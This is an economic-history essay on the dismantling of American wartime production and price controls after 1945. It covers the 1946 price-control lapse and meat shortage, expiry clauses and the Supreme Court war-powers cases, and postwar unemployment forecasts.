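The Civilian Production Administration inherited orders that were still in force in fields such as textiles and construction. While the statutes behind those orders lasted, it could also have issued new ones without going back to Congress. It is harder to establish how far it brought back abandoned controls in 1946.

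Closing an agency reverses wartime expansion if firms can then do things they could not do before, and the reversal is more secure if the government would need new legal authority to stop them again. The revocations of August 1945 allowed firms to do much that had been restricted, but left the government's legal authority to restrict them intact. The board's closure on 3 November changed neither what firms could do nor what authority the government held. Dating the end of American production control to the board's abolition would therefore place it more than two months late and overlook the authority that survived.

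An agency can also lose its power before it loses its legal authority, as the National War Labor Board did. The unions' no-strike pledge lapsed when the war was won. Truman asked the unions to keep accepting the board's decisions but failed to persuade them, and the board's members told him that it could no longer handle the crisis. The board stayed open until the end of the year, when a similarly organized National Wage Stabilization Board took over wage control.

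### Businessmen in charge

One explanation for the easy end of production controls is that businessmen on leave from their firms ran them. These men had careers to return to, so they had little to lose if the board closed. They might also have seen controls as a wartime nuisance and wanted their own companies to be free of them.

So many officials resigned in the summer of 1944 to return to private jobs that Truman's appeal to the staff a year later seems to have been more than politeness. Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that the Controlled Materials Plan took so long to start partly because few people with the right experience would move to Washington full time. An agency with these staffing problems is easier to shrink than to expand. The board's leaders also wanted it to end. In the autumn of 1943, Nelson and another vice chairman had decided that controls should be removed quickly. According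 to Bernstein, Krug told a closed meeting of the House Appropriations Committee on 10 September 1945 that it should liquidate the board quickly, contrary to Truman's policy.

But the officials' previous jobs did not reliably predict which side they took. Wilson, on leave from General Electric, opposed an early return to civilian production. Bowles had run an advertising agency and fought to keep the controls. Krug, who removed them, had come from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company.

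Bernstein stresses that agencies quarreled and that businessmen were indecisive and disagreed with one another. In July 1945, when the government still expected the war with Japan to last into 1946, the large car manufacturers' advisory committee asked the board to end all civilian priorities by the end of August instead of the end of the year. Bernstein explains that without priorities the large manufacturers could obtain scarce materials that smaller firms and other industries might otherwise have used. At least one small car producer had asked for priority help in June because it could not get enough steel. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, had argued in 1944 that such help was unnecessary because established business relationships would protect consumers, but a new firm had no such relationships.

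On this reading, production controls ended easily because the firms best placed to object expected to do well without them. Steel was still scarce, but the mills and their regular customers now decided who got it, instead of the board. Small firms did complain, and a Senate committee held hearings in 1946 that covered their difficulty getting steel.

Bernstein's account is more convincing about who gained than about why the board acted. Large manufacturers wanted the controls removed, but that does not establish that Krug removed them for that reason. He had his own legal argument, and he may have believed that markets would work faster. Bernstein relies partly on interviews from 1961 and 1962, and on notes of a 1947 interview with Bowles, who had lost the argument. Bernstein also finds that the main small-business organizations never took a position on removing the board's controls, which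 might mean that they had no idea what was coming or, equally, that they were content to see the controls go.

The public's view is also uncertain. *Postlude to War* describes opinion as heavily against keeping controls that had not existed in peacetime. But Bernstein found no general poll from 1945 on the board's controls, only polls on price controls, which most people did not want to end. In August 1945, 16 percent of people with an opinion wanted price controls to end and 74 percent did not. By October the figures were 21 and 72 percent.

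## How price control ended in 1946

Price ceilings outlasted the War Production Board by a year, and their removal was much less orderly. Krug had wanted to close his board, but Chester Bowles wanted to keep ceilings until supply caught up with demand, and most of the public favored price control until the autumn of 1946. Truman vetoed a renewal of the price control law because he thought it too weak, but by mid-November he had abandoned nearly all the ceilings except those on rents, sugar and rice.

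### Ceilings, subsidies and coupons

The OPA's first general control on retail prices was a freeze, which from 18 May 1942 barred most shops from charging more for an article than their own highest price that March. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumers' Prices in the United States, 1942-48* (1949), consumer prices still rose 7.8 percent over the next year, and food prices 17.6 percent. One reason was that the law at first exempted farm products selling below "parity", a target price that rose with farmers' own costs. The freeze was also hard to enforce. Legal maximums differed from shop to shop, so to prove an overcharge an inspector had to establish what that shop had charged in March 1942.

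In 1943 the OPA replaced the freeze on most groceries with ceilings in dollars and cents. It sorted food stores into four classes and set a price for each brand and package size. By the end of June it had done this for about 1,000 items in some 200 cities, so a shopper could tell whether a grocer was overcharging without knowing his past prices. The government also paid subsidies to food processors to cover the gap between high farm prices and lower ceilings, and the price of butter fell by five cents a pound in a month.

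From May 1943 to June 1946, food prices rose less than 2 percent and rents 0.5 percent, but clothing prices rose 22.9 percent. Clothing came in too many styles and fabrics for the OPA to standardize, and manufacturers dropped their cheapest lines when the permitted margins on them were thin.

The OPA relied on paid agents, the courts and what Truman called "thousands of volunteers" in a radio address of 29 June 1946 (Truman Library, 1946). *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, March 1, 1946* (Truman Library, 1946) records Clinton Anderson, the Secretary of Agriculture, complaining that the agency did not have nearly enough people to enforce the law. A Senate committee was nevertheless cutting its budget. Senator Kenneth McKellar objected to the OPA's methods, describing agents who found a sugar dealer's stocks short and then took him to court for a fine or an injunction.

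Rationing had helped enforce price ceilings. A butcher needed his customers' coupons to get more meat, and his supplier had to account for them. Anyone who sold meat off the books was left with too few coupons, which is why black marketeers stole and forged them. Rationing also limited each household's demand, so fewer customers were willing to pay more than the ceiling price. Bowles told the cabinet in March that the OPA had lost "a strong enforcement arm" when meat rationing ended, because it had lost a check on where meat went.

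Anderson blamed a strike instead. He said the big packers generally obeyed the ceilings, but the strike had left them with nothing to process, and small firms that ignored the rules had taken their business. He also said that the OPA had the black market under control the previous summer, when meat was still rationed, which fits Bowles's explanation as well as his own. Illegal gasoline sales, by contrast, stopped soon after gasoline rationing ended, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Rationing probably mattered more for meat because meat stayed scarce.

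The removal of production controls also weakened the ceilings. Once the government stopped directing materials toward cheap goods, manufacturers would make them only for a higher price. The Office of Price Administration's *Seventeenth Quarterly Report for the Period Ended March 31, 1946* (1946) attributes a growing number of industry-wide price increases to this change. The government had removed two supports of price control by the end of 1945 but still tried to keep the ceilings.

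### The veto and the lapse

The price control law was due to expire on 30 June 1946. Truman first asked Congress to renew it in September 1945 and repeated the request four times. Bowles, who had moved from the OPA to become Economic Stabilization Director, also urged members of Congress many times to renew the law, but majorities in both houses rejected his arguments.

Prices were already rising faster before the law expired. The Office of Price Administration's *Eighteenth Quarterly Report for the Period Ended June 30, 1946* (1946) reports that consumer prices rose 2.4 percent between March and June, compared with 4.1 percent over the previous 34 months. A policy adopted that February had allowed firms to count approved wage increases when they applied for higher prices, and the OPA had also relaxed its own standards to speed up reconversion.

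Congress passed a renewal on 28 June. An amendment by Senator Robert Taft, an Ohio Republican, entitled manufacturers to their 1941 selling price plus every increase in cost since. Another, by Senator Kenneth Wherry, restored the percentage markups that wholesalers and retailers had taken in January 1946. Suppose a washing machine left the factory at $50 in 1941 and now cost $15 more to make. Its factory ceiling would rise to $65, and a shop with a 40 percent markup would add $26 instead of $20.

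Truman (1946), in *Veto of the Price Control Bill*, wrote that the choice was "between inflation with a statute and inflation without one." He objected partly because the new ceilings would depend on what each manufacturer had charged in 1941, usually in the first half of October. The OPA would lose most of its uniform prices and would have to research a firm's 1941 prices for every prosecution. He also argued that the promise of higher prices would slow deliveries, because sellers would wait for the increases. Farmers were already holding back livestock in June for that reason.

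The old law was still due to expire after the veto. Taft said that Truman had chosen "to take all the chances of chaos". Time reported that the House sustained the veto by a margin of 38 votes within minutes of hearing the message. A temporary extension needed unanimous consent in the Senate, and Senator W. Lee O'Daniel of Texas objected. Bowles resigned that week, apparently to strengthen Truman's position. Control of prices and rents lapsed at midnight on 30 June.

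### Twenty-five days without ceilings

The table gives the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly changes, in percent. The bureau measured from the middle of one month to the middle of the next, so its July figure includes only the first two weeks without price control, and most of the effect of lifting controls on meat on 14 October appears in the November figure.

| | All items | Food | Price controls |
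|---|---|---|---|
| July 1946 | 5.9 | 13.8 | None from 1 July until the second act on 25 July |
| August | 2.1 | 3.3 | Restored, but not on most farm products |
| September | 1.2 | 1.7 | Ceilings on meat again from the end of August |
| October | 1.9 | 3.4 | Meat freed on 14 October |
| November | 2.4 | 4.3 | Most other ceilings end on 9 November |
| December | 0.7 | −1.0 | Rents, sugar and rice only |
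| January 1947 | 0.0 | −1.1 | As in December |
| February | −0.1 | −0.8 | As in December |
| March | 2.0 | 3.9 | As in December |

Consumer prices rose 17.3 percent over the nine months, then the fastest rate in the history of the index. About a third of the increase came in the first month. The bureau's text gives the August increase as 1.9 percent, but the 2.1 percent in its table fits the nine-month total slightly better.

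Average meat prices rose 25 to 45 percent in July, depending on the meat, and butter rose nearly 20 cents a pound. Clothing rose only about 1 percent, because shops waited to see whether controls would return. Basic commodities, which reach consumers later, went up faster. Truman told Congress that 28 of them had risen 24.8 percent in 26 days, after rising 13.1 percent in the previous three years (Truman Library 1946). Some landlords immediately sent notices of higher rents. New York was better protected than most places because the state had passed a law in March to continue the OPA's rent ceilings, and Governor Thomas Dewey invoked it immediately.

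Truman signed a second act "with reluctance" on 25 July. Its pricing rule used profits from 1940, a less exceptional year than 1941, and the average price in an industry, which let the OPA keep uniform ceilings. The act created an independent Price Decontrol Board to settle disputes over timing. But it declared rapid decontrol national policy and exempted a large share of farm products from ceilings until at least 21 August. After that, the government could reimpose ceilings only on farm products in short supply.

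### The meat shortage

At the end of August the government restored ceilings on livestock and meat but left dairy products, grain, poultry and eggs uncontrolled. The new ceilings would have cut meat prices by more than 20 percent. Truman could not make anyone sell at those prices, and producers held back their animals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics records that meat was "not generally obtainable".

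Truman denied that the ceilings had caused the shortage. He told reporters that farmers had rushed cattle to slaughter in July and August to get the high prices, and that many of those animals would normally have been fed until autumn. Both the ceilings and the early slaughter could have contributed, because a farmer who sold half his herd in July had fewer cattle to sell in October and also had good reason to keep them until the ceiling rose.

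Members of Truman's own party were less patient. John McCormack, the House majority leader, had led the fights for price control, but his Boston constituents wanted meat, so he asked for a 60-day suspension of the ceilings. According to Time, this would have got the Democrats past the election of 5 November. Ed Kelly, a Chicago party boss who had also supported controls, went to Washington to make the same request because about 40,000 packinghouse workers in his city were unemployed. Truman at first refused, and predicted that cattle from the high pastures would soon relieve the shortage.

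Truman ended price controls on meat on 14 October, so we can't know how long the shortage would have lasted under them. Meat soon became plentiful, at prices about 9 percent above those of August and more than 50 percent above June's ceilings. Fattening a steer takes longer than a few weeks, so producers must have been holding back at least some of this meat, though the seasonal arrival of grass-fed cattle probably added to the supply.

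Freeing meat made the remaining ceilings harder to keep. Makers of other goods could now expect their own ceilings to be lifted next, so they had reason to hold back their stock until then. On 9 November Truman ended nearly all the remaining price ceilings and all wage controls. In his statement (Truman Library, 1946), he called the withholding of goods the major problem and said it threatened parts of the economy "with paralysis". He blamed the law Congress had given him, saying that under it price control had lost the popular support it needed.

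Sugar and rice stayed under control because they were scarce worldwide. Truman kept rent control because tenants could not refuse what a landlord asked, and it lasted long enough that its legal basis was questioned in court. Rent control was also easier to enforce, because a landlord who holds an apartment off the market loses rent every month, while a farmer can keep feeding his cattle as he waits for a better price.

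### Increases that the ceilings had hidden

Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued in their monetary history of the United States (1963) that much of the jump in the index reflected price increases that had taken place earlier. Sellers under a ceiling can make the product worse, stop making the cheap version or secretly charge extra, and the official index misses most of this. When the ceiling is removed, the quoted price rises to what people were in effect already paying. The index therefore understates inflation under price control and overstates it afterwards.

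The Bureau of Labor Statistics accepts that declining quality hid some of the wartime rise in prices, but it estimates that the effect was modest. Wartime blankets had less wool in them, and cotton cloth had fewer threads. By 1945 the index understated the rise in prices by an estimated five percentage points, most of which disappeared as quality recovered. Even if all five points had shown up in the index between June 1946 and March 1947, the true increase over that period would still have been about 12 or 13 percent.

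That estimate may be too low for food, whose price rose most. The bureau cites a February 1944 speech in which Bowles said that black markets added 3 to 4 percent to the average cost of food. Bowles had reason to judge his own agency favorably, and the black market had not yet peaked. In July 1946 the president of the Omaha stockyards claimed that 80 percent of consumers were already paying more than the ceiling price for meat. He was not a neutral source either, and nobody seems to have measured the black market reliably at its peak.

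Subsidies had also hidden part of the cost by shifting it to taxpayers. About half of the increase in beef and milk prices between June and December 1946 replaced subsidies that the government had stopped paying.

Friedman and Schwartz were probably right that the July figures exaggerate how suddenly prices changed. If so, price control was weaker in its last year than the index suggests, and the government had lost some of its power over prices before the law lapsed.

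### Lobbying, shortages and divided officials

Historians still argue about whether price control was worth keeping. Elrod, in *Full Employment without Inflation*, notes that scholars often treat the OPA as the one exception to a general rule against price control. Flamm (1996), in *Price Controls, Politics, and the Perils of Policy by Analogy*, reports the views of two economists. Hugh Rockoff concludes that wartime control worked without a massive bureaucracy. Paul Evans agrees that it curbed inflation but thinks tighter monetary policy would have done the same, with higher output and employment.

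The OPA attributed its troubles to a "campaign to kill price control". The campaigners argued that higher prices would bring out more goods, which would then bring prices down. The agency replied that civilian production was already at record levels. It also compared prices with hourly wages in 15 industries and found that in 11, prices had risen by more than the wage increases required. This comparison favors the OPA somewhat, because it leaves out any loss of output per hour during reconversion. But corporate profits also support the agency's case. After taxes, they reached a record in the second quarter of 1946, so industry as a whole did not need the Taft amendment to stay in business.

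At least at first, lobbying succeeded without changing the public's mind. The large majorities against ending price controls in 1945 seem to have lasted well into the next year. In March 1946 Robert Hannegan, the Democratic national chairman, told the cabinet that the complaints came from businessmen and that ordinary people wanted controls to continue. After the veto, the White House counted 50 telegrams for Truman to every one against him, though people who answer a president's radio appeal are hardly a fair sample. On 5 October 1946, after weeks of meat shortages, a Gallup poll cited by Flamm found for the first time that less than half the country favored keeping price controls.

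The public turned against price control more than three months after Congress had tried to cripple it, so pressure from producers, including farmers' pressure on their representatives, explains the weak law better than public anger does. Anger at the shortage is the better explanation for why Truman gave up so soon after insisting that he would not. The two causes are hard to separate completely, because producers helped to cause the shortage by holding goods back. According to Truman, some did so to force decontrol. Others were only waiting for a better price.

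The administration was also divided. According to Flamm, officials in August 1945 disagreed about whether price controls would help the transition to peace, and about whether inflation or unemployment was the greater danger. John Snyder, the director of reconversion, and Bowles clashed repeatedly that winter. Anderson's Department of Agriculture also quarreled with the OPA. McKellar told the cabinet that many senators suspected the agency of trying to perpetuate itself, which Truman called "entirely erroneous". Even Bowles did not want ceilings to become permanent. In his 1946 book *Tomorrow Without Fear*, he expected consumer spending and fiscal policy to sustain prosperity.

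These divisions probably weakened support for the OPA in Congress when the agency most needed it. They are a less convincing explanation for the final collapse, because by October 1946 even a united cabinet would have had no quick way to get cattle to market.

### Reasoning from 1918

Officials also had the aftermath of the First World War in mind. The government had let price controls lapse soon after the armistice of November 1918. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *One hundred years of price change*, prices then rose at an annual rate of 17.3 percent until June 1920 and fell by more than 20 percent over the next two years, during a severe recession. The economists Paul Samuelson and Everett Hagen published a study of the episode in 1943. In September 1945 Truman told Congress, "We must be sure this time not to repeat that bitter mistake." He referred to the episode again in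 his veto message and his radio address the following June.

Flamm argues that earlier historians underrated how much policymakers relied on history. Bernstein, for instance, had stressed mediocre advisers and the demands of interest groups. In Flamm's view, policymakers had more independence than Bernstein's account suggests, and they drew on history when deciding how to use it.

The First World War was a poor guide in some respects. Prices had risen at an annual rate of 19.1 percent between July 1916 and the armistice, slightly faster than they rose afterwards, so it is hard to blame the later inflation mainly on the end of controls. Those controls had also been patchy. According to the Office of Price Administration's *Sixteenth Quarterly Report*, consumer prices had risen 31 percent by the victory over Japan, compared with 62 percent by the armistice of 1918.

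Officials also could not tell from the analogy which danger to prepare for, because the years after 1918 had brought both inflation and a slump. People who feared either rising prices or unemployment could cite that period. In his September message, Truman warned against repeating 1919 but played down the risk of inflation. By the end of October he was warning of both dangers.

The OPA had warned of "boom and bust". Prices jumped when the ceilings were lifted, much as they had in 1919, but no comparable bust followed. Consumer prices kept rising until the late summer of 1948. Over the next six months they fell less than half as far as they had in the six months after the 1920 peak. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the smaller decline to less speculation, more careful management of inventories and stronger purchasing power among ordinary buyers.

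Bowles and Truman described a real precedent fairly accurately, but they wrongly assumed that a similar beginning would lead to a similar end. The economies of 1919 and 1946 differed in ways that mattered more than their resemblance. Anyone who cites the demobilization of 1945 as a precedent for reversing a later expansion of government risks making the same mistake.

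## How legal powers ended, and how long courts let them last

American price control lapsed in June 1946 even though Congress had voted to renew it and Truman wanted it to continue. Truman vetoed the renewal bill because he and Congress could not agree on terms, and the old law had an expiry clause, which ends a legal power on a set date or event unless the legislature renews it. If the law had run until Congress repealed it, price control would have stayed fully in force after the veto.

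The default matters because changing a law takes more votes than blocking a change. A bill needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses if he vetoes it. On a full vote in 1946, that meant 218 representatives and 49 senators, or 290 and 64 to override a veto. Suppose a president wants to keep a wartime power and 230 representatives want to end it. If the power lasts until Congress repeals it, the 230 are 60 votes short of overriding his veto in the House, and they need two-thirds of the Senate as well. If it expires in June, its supporters need a majority to renew it, and the 230 can vote the renewal down.

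### End conditions in the main statutes

The first two conditions in the table come from *Fleming v. Mohawk Wrecking & Lumber Co* (1947), a U.S. Supreme Court case on price control. The other two come from the U.S. Code's *Title 50.-War and National Defense, Appendix* and *Title 50.-War, Appendix*.

| Statute | What it allowed | When it ended |
|---|---|---|
| First War Powers Act, 1941 | Moving functions between agencies | Six months after "the termination of the war" |
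| Emergency Price Control Act, 1942, as amended in 1946 | Price and rent ceilings | 30 June 1947, or earlier if the president or both houses declared the authority unnecessary for national defense |
| Second War Powers Act, 1942, as amended in March 1947 | Priorities and allocation of materials | "only until March 31, 1947", with some exceptions until 30 June |
| War Mobilization and Reconversion Act, 1944 | An office to plan the return to peace | "shall terminate on June 30, 1947" |

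Congress could end price control early by concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in each house but no presidential signature, so a president could not have used his veto to keep the power.

When Congress rewrote the end condition of the Second War Powers Act in March 1947, it declared that any controls still needed should rest on "restrictive, specific legislation" instead of broad war powers. The government could keep allocating a short list of things until the end of June, including tin, antimony, rope fiber, the antibiotic streptomycin and the use of railway equipment. Under the act it could allocate only what it was already allocating on 24 March, so officials could no longer use it to revive a control they had dropped. But Congress extended some of these powers again that July, and the U.S. Code records further amendments to the July law as late as June 1948.

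Congress passed the War Mobilization and Reconversion Act in October 1944, seven months before Germany surrendered. The act created an office whose director had a two-year term. His duties included having agencies study which wartime bodies the government could eliminate and which controls it could relax. The act's main provisions expired in 1947, on the date set in 1944. According to a later edition of the U.S. Code, Congress did not repeal the sections that created the office until 1966. Legislatures have little reason to spend time on laws that nobody uses, so without the end date the office might have kept its legal basis for another 19 years.

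### When the war was over

The First War Powers Act set no calendar date for its expiry, and the war legally continued after the fighting stopped. Different wartime statutes referred to the end of hostilities, the end of the emergency or the end of the war. The fighting was over by September 1945, but Truman did not proclaim the end of hostilities until 31 December 1946. The state of war with Germany lasted until October 1951, and the one with Japan until April 1952. A power that Congress had granted for the duration of the war could therefore remain in force for more than six years after the fighting ended.

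Truman's proclamation ended the government's powers under about 20 statutes immediately and under 33 others later, usually after six months. When he announced it, a reporter asked whether it ended the Smith-Connally Act, a wartime law on strikes. Truman thought it did, and his attorney general added that this would take six months. "It is hard to remember every one of those 53 laws," Truman said, according to the Truman Library's transcript.

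The proclamation did not affect laws that depended on the national emergencies Roosevelt had declared in 1939 and 1941. Truman dealt with more than 100 of these laws in a message to Congress that February (Truman Library, 1947). He asked Congress to repeal only 24 outright. Some were minor, such as the suspension of the duty on coconuts and a law that let a federal hospital serve a butter substitute.

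Another 36 were permanent laws that came into force only in an emergency. One let the government take control of ships in American ports. Truman told the departments to stop using their powers under these laws by 15 March, but he recommended that Congress keep the laws for future emergencies. A later president would not need a new statute to use the powers again.

On 25 July 1947, the U.S. Congress' *Joint Resolution To terminate certain emergency and war powers* (1947) repealed dozens of provisions immediately, including the one that had let agencies employ businessmen for a dollar a year, and gave others up to another year. For a further list of laws, including the one that let the Army take over the airport at Little Rock, Arkansas, the resolution set its own date as the end of the war and of both emergencies. The war legally continued for laws that Congress had not listed. Truman said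 when he signed the resolution that it was not yet possible to provide for "terminating all war and emergency powers", as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Woods v. Cloyd W. Miller Co* (1948) records.

### Challenges in court

A lumber company, a landlord and a German internee all argued in court that the government's war powers had ended with the fighting. They faced an awkward precedent from the First World War. After the armistice of 1918, Congress banned the sale of liquor for drinking until the war and mobilization were over, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Hamilton v. Kentucky Distilleries* (1919). The text published by the legal website FindLaw indicates that both sides accepted that the armistice alone had left Congress's power over liquor intact.

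Mohawk Wrecking & Lumber resisted a subpoena from a district office of the Office of Price Administration (OPA). By the time the Supreme Court heard the case in April 1947, nearly all price ceilings had ended, and Truman had merged the OPA with three other agencies into an Office of Temporary Controls. The company's side argued that he had no authority to move the OPA's powers, and that any such authority had ended with hostilities. The Court rejected both arguments and held that the war power covered at least law enforcement problems that "arise during the period of hostilities but do not cease with them".

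This was a fairly modest ruling, since Congress had expressly kept people liable for violations committed before the price control law expired. A firm that was free to set its own prices in 1947 could still be investigated for what it had charged in 1945. There were many violations to pursue, as the government had started 31,094 civil suits under the law in the year to June 1946, 14 times as many as three years earlier.

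*Woods* went further because it concerned a law that Congress passed after hostilities had ended. The Housing and Rent Act took effect on 1 July 1947 and continued wartime rent ceilings. The next day the Cloyd W. Miller Company asked its Cleveland-area tenants for increases of 40 and 60 percent. When the government sued, a federal district judge ruled that Truman's proclamation had begun "peace-in-fact" and that Congress could no longer regulate rents under its war power.

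In February 1948 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed him without dissent. Justice William Douglas wrote that the war power lets Congress deal with a current problem if the war was "a direct and immediate cause" of it. The war had held back home building, which fell from 715,000 new homes in 1941 to 169,000 in 1944. Nearly 12 million veterans then came home in two years and needed housing. The speed of demobilization, usually the main evidence that the wartime state was shrinking, had become a legal reason to keep one of its controls.

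Douglas accepted that the effects of a modern war could last "for years and years", and that a power to address all of them might override the other limits on Congress. He wrote that the decision had no such implications and that courts could still review particular uses of the power. But he did not explain how remote an effect would have to be before Congress could no longer use the power to address it.

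Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but was more worried. He called the war power "the most dangerous one to free government in the whole catalogue of powers". He wrote that governments invoke it in haste and that judges interpret it under the same passions as everyone else. If it lasted as long as the war's consequences did, it would be "as permanent as the war debts". He also refused to let a government prolong its powers by keeping a state of war in law after the war had in fact ended. He voted to uphold rent control because the United States still had armies abroad and had not made peace with its enemies. In *Wood v. Miller*, a teaching edition of the case, Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013) describe the decision as a seemingly straightforward application of the older precedents. That may be right, but Jackson's objection applied to those precedents too.

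Four months later the Court relied on his sentence about armies abroad in the case of Kurt Ludecke. Ludecke was a German who had joined the Nazi party, fallen out with it, escaped from a concentration camp in 1934 and published a book in America called *I Knew Hitler*. The US government arrested him the day after Pearl Harbor. In January 1946, eight months after Germany surrendered, the attorney general ordered his removal as a dangerous enemy alien. The order rested on the Alien Enemy Act of 1798, which applies when there is "a declared war". Another 530 people were waiting to learn whether the government could remove them in the same way.

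In *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order five to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that "war does not cease with a cease-fire order" and that ending one is a political act. Neither Congress nor the president had ended the war with Germany, so it continued, and courts could not review whether Ludecke was dangerous. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, called the idea that the country was still at war with Germany "a pure fiction", because Germany no longer had a government able to fight. He also pointed out that after the First World War the attorney general had told Congress he could not deport interned Germans under the 1798 act. Congress then passed a new law requiring fair hearings. Douglas joined the dissent although he had written the opinions in both earlier cases, and Jackson joined the majority despite his warning in *Woods*.

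In a footnote, Frankfurter wrote that Congress could end a statute on "a day certain or a defined event". If Congress instead tied the statute to the existence of a war, the political branches would decide when it ended. Black was more convincing about conditions in Germany, but anyone drafting a law was safer following Frankfurter's footnote, because courts were unlikely to supply an end date that Congress had left out.

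### The emergency of 1950

Truman proclaimed a new national emergency in December 1950, after China entered the Korean War. It had no end date and revived many standing powers of the kind he had set aside in 1947. The armistice of July 1953 stopped the fighting in Korea, but no president ended the emergency. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, and in September 1978, more than 25 years after the armistice, the act ended the powers that rested on the emergency.

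The Supreme Court restrained Truman during the Korean War. In 1952 he ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. According to FindLaw, he acted without authorization from Congress, and the Court rejected the claim that an emergency gave him inherent power to seize them. But the decision concerned a power Congress had not granted, and it left in force the emergency and the powers that statutes attached to it.

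Under the 1976 act a new emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, so the person who uses the power can also extend it. President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors have kept renewing it. The act originally allowed Congress to end an emergency by concurrent resolution. After a Supreme Court decision in 1983 made such provisions unenforceable, Congress substituted a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end an emergency that President Donald Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

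### Whether expiry clauses caused the reversal

Expiry clauses did not cause most of the reversal after 1945. The War Production Board dropped most of its orders about four months before its main statute was due to expire, and Truman lifted most price ceilings more than seven months before the price control law was due to end. HyperWar's list of war agencies shows that he closed many of them by executive order before the end of 1945, including the Office of Civilian Defense in June 1945 and the Foreign Economic Administration in September. The Committee on Physical Fitness closed because it received no more money. A short deadline also meant little when Truman could extend it himself. In September 1945 he revived a board on compensation for 60 days, then extended it two weeks later.

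Officials may have given up powers early because they knew the powers would soon lapse, in which case the expiry clauses mattered more than they seem to have. This might apply to Krug, since in August 1945 the Second War Powers Act was due to expire at the end of the year. But his legal argument for removing controls was about the purpose of the WPB's authority, and Congress later extended the act twice, to June 1946 and then to March 1947.

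The expiration clauses mattered more in the 1946 fight over price controls. The old law was expiring, so Truman could not keep it in force by vetoing its replacement, and within a month he had signed a weaker version.

Expiry also removed legal authority that the revocations of August 1945 had left in place but the government no longer used. The draft law expired in March 1947, so when Truman wanted conscription back a year later, he had to ask Congress for a new law. Congress passed one within months.

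## Why the economy could absorb the change

Many American economists expected mass unemployment to return with peace, because the government was about to stop buying munitions and send home millions of soldiers who would need jobs. Private employers hired most of these soldiers within about a year, and economists still disagree about why the transition went so smoothly.

### Forecasts of a new depression

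The best-known warning is Paul Samuelson's, in a collection edited by Harris (1943). He predicted "the greatest period of unemployment and industrial dislocation which any economy has ever faced" if the war ended within six months and the government again rushed to demobilize, drop price controls and cut its deficits (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Keynes vs. Reality*, 2011). The war lasted another two and a half years, so his prediction was never tested as worded. But the government later did nearly everything else he had warned against, and no depression followed. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal expected an "epidemic of violence", according to *Economic Recovery* (Bohanon 2012), a policy brief that argues against government stimulus.

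Government economists made more detailed forecasts in the summer of 1945. In *Review of Economic Forecasts for the Transition Period*, Sapir (1949), who had worked on one of these forecasts, tries to explain why they failed. He focuses on the projections of Everett Hagen, Samuelson's co-author, who expected 8.1 million unemployed in the first quarter of 1946. The actual number was 2.7 million.

Later writers sometimes exaggerate the error. *1946*, a post on the economics blog TheMoneyIllusion, claims that Keynesian economists predicted unemployment of 25 or even 35 percent. Hagen's figure equals about 15 percent of the civilian labor force, roughly the official unemployment rate for 1940.

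Hagen and his colleagues began with spending that they thought would not depend on people's incomes, including government purchases and the cars, houses and machinery that they expected to sell as fast as industry could produce them. They worked out how much income this spending would create, and then how much of that income people would spend on food, clothing and services. Families unable to find a new car spent much of the money on clothes, jewelry, restaurant meals and drink, but the forecasters had assumed they would save it, as they had during the war.

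Early in 1946, consumers were spending at a rate of $121 billion a year, well above the published forecast of $99.5 billion. The forecasters had underestimated disposable income by $17 billion because they did not foresee how far wages and prices would rise, how much Congress would cut taxes, or how much the government would pay to veterans. They also underestimated how much people would spend at a given income. At the actual disposable income of $138.1 billion a year, their method gives consumer spending of $110.8 billion. The prewar pattern, in which Americans spent about 81 cents of every extra dollar of disposable income, gives $118.6 billion, which is closer to the actual figure.

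Government purchases fell faster than Hagen had expected, to a rate of $39.6 billion instead of $49 billion. Slower spending cuts than expected therefore do not explain why the economy avoided a depression.

Some economists made better forecasts. W. S. Woytinsky, who worked for the Social Security Board, reasoned from the aftermath of earlier wars that people had been saving "for a bright day" and would soon want to spend. He forecast 2.3 million unemployed in August 1946, and the Census Bureau counted 2.1 million. According to Woytinsky, the head of a war agency had filed one of his earlier memoranda with a note calling it too absurd to read. His success was partly luck. He forecast even lower output than Hagen did, and got unemployment right only because he also expected output per hour to fall much more than it did. Lawrence Klein forecast inflation and low unemployment with a mathematical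 model, so using models was not in itself the mistake.

### Where the soldiers and munitions workers went

Higgs (1992), in *Wartime Prosperity*, argues that low unemployment during the war did not show that the economy was healthy, because conscription alone would have produced it. Between 1940 and 1944 the armed forces grew by 10.87 million people, while official unemployment fell by 7.45 million. The economy faced a harder test when those people needed civilian work. The table gives Higgs's later count, in millions.

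| | 1945 | 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | 12.12 | 1.58 |
| Civilians working for the forces | 2.63 | 0.86 |
| War industry | 11.0 | 0.79 |
| **All military-related employment** | 25.75 | 3.23 |
| Other civilian employment | 39.1 | 55.4 |
| Unemployed civilians | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Military-related employment fell from 39.2 percent of the labor force to 5.3 percent, while civilian unemployment rose only from 1.9 to 3.9 percent. Most of the shift happened in the first year, with military-related employment down to 8.9 percent in fiscal year 1946.

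Not everyone who left war work found another job. Military-related employment fell by 22.5 million, while other civilian employment rose by 16.3 million and unemployment by 1.4 million. The remaining people, nearly five million, left the labor force. Many were women, teenagers and older people who had taken jobs during the war, and some of them would probably have stayed if employers had wanted them. If all five million had kept looking for work and found none, unemployment in 1947 would have been about 11 percent. That estimate is certainly too high, since many of them wanted to leave, but the official 3.9 percent somewhat understates how hard the adjustment was.

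### A slump in the accounts

Private output, which leaves out government purchases, rose by 29.5 percent in 1946. Real gross domestic product (GDP), which includes those purchases and measures the value of everything the country produced after allowing for inflation, fell by 20.6 percent in the official figures, more than in the worst year of the 1930s.

Private output could grow by 29.5 percent while total output fell by 20.6 percent because the government had been buying so much. Bohanon puts its spending at 55 percent of GDP in 1944. If an economy produces 55 units for the government and 45 for private buyers, growth of 29.5 percent raises private output to about 58 units. If the government cuts its purchases to 21 units, total output still falls from 100 to about 79.

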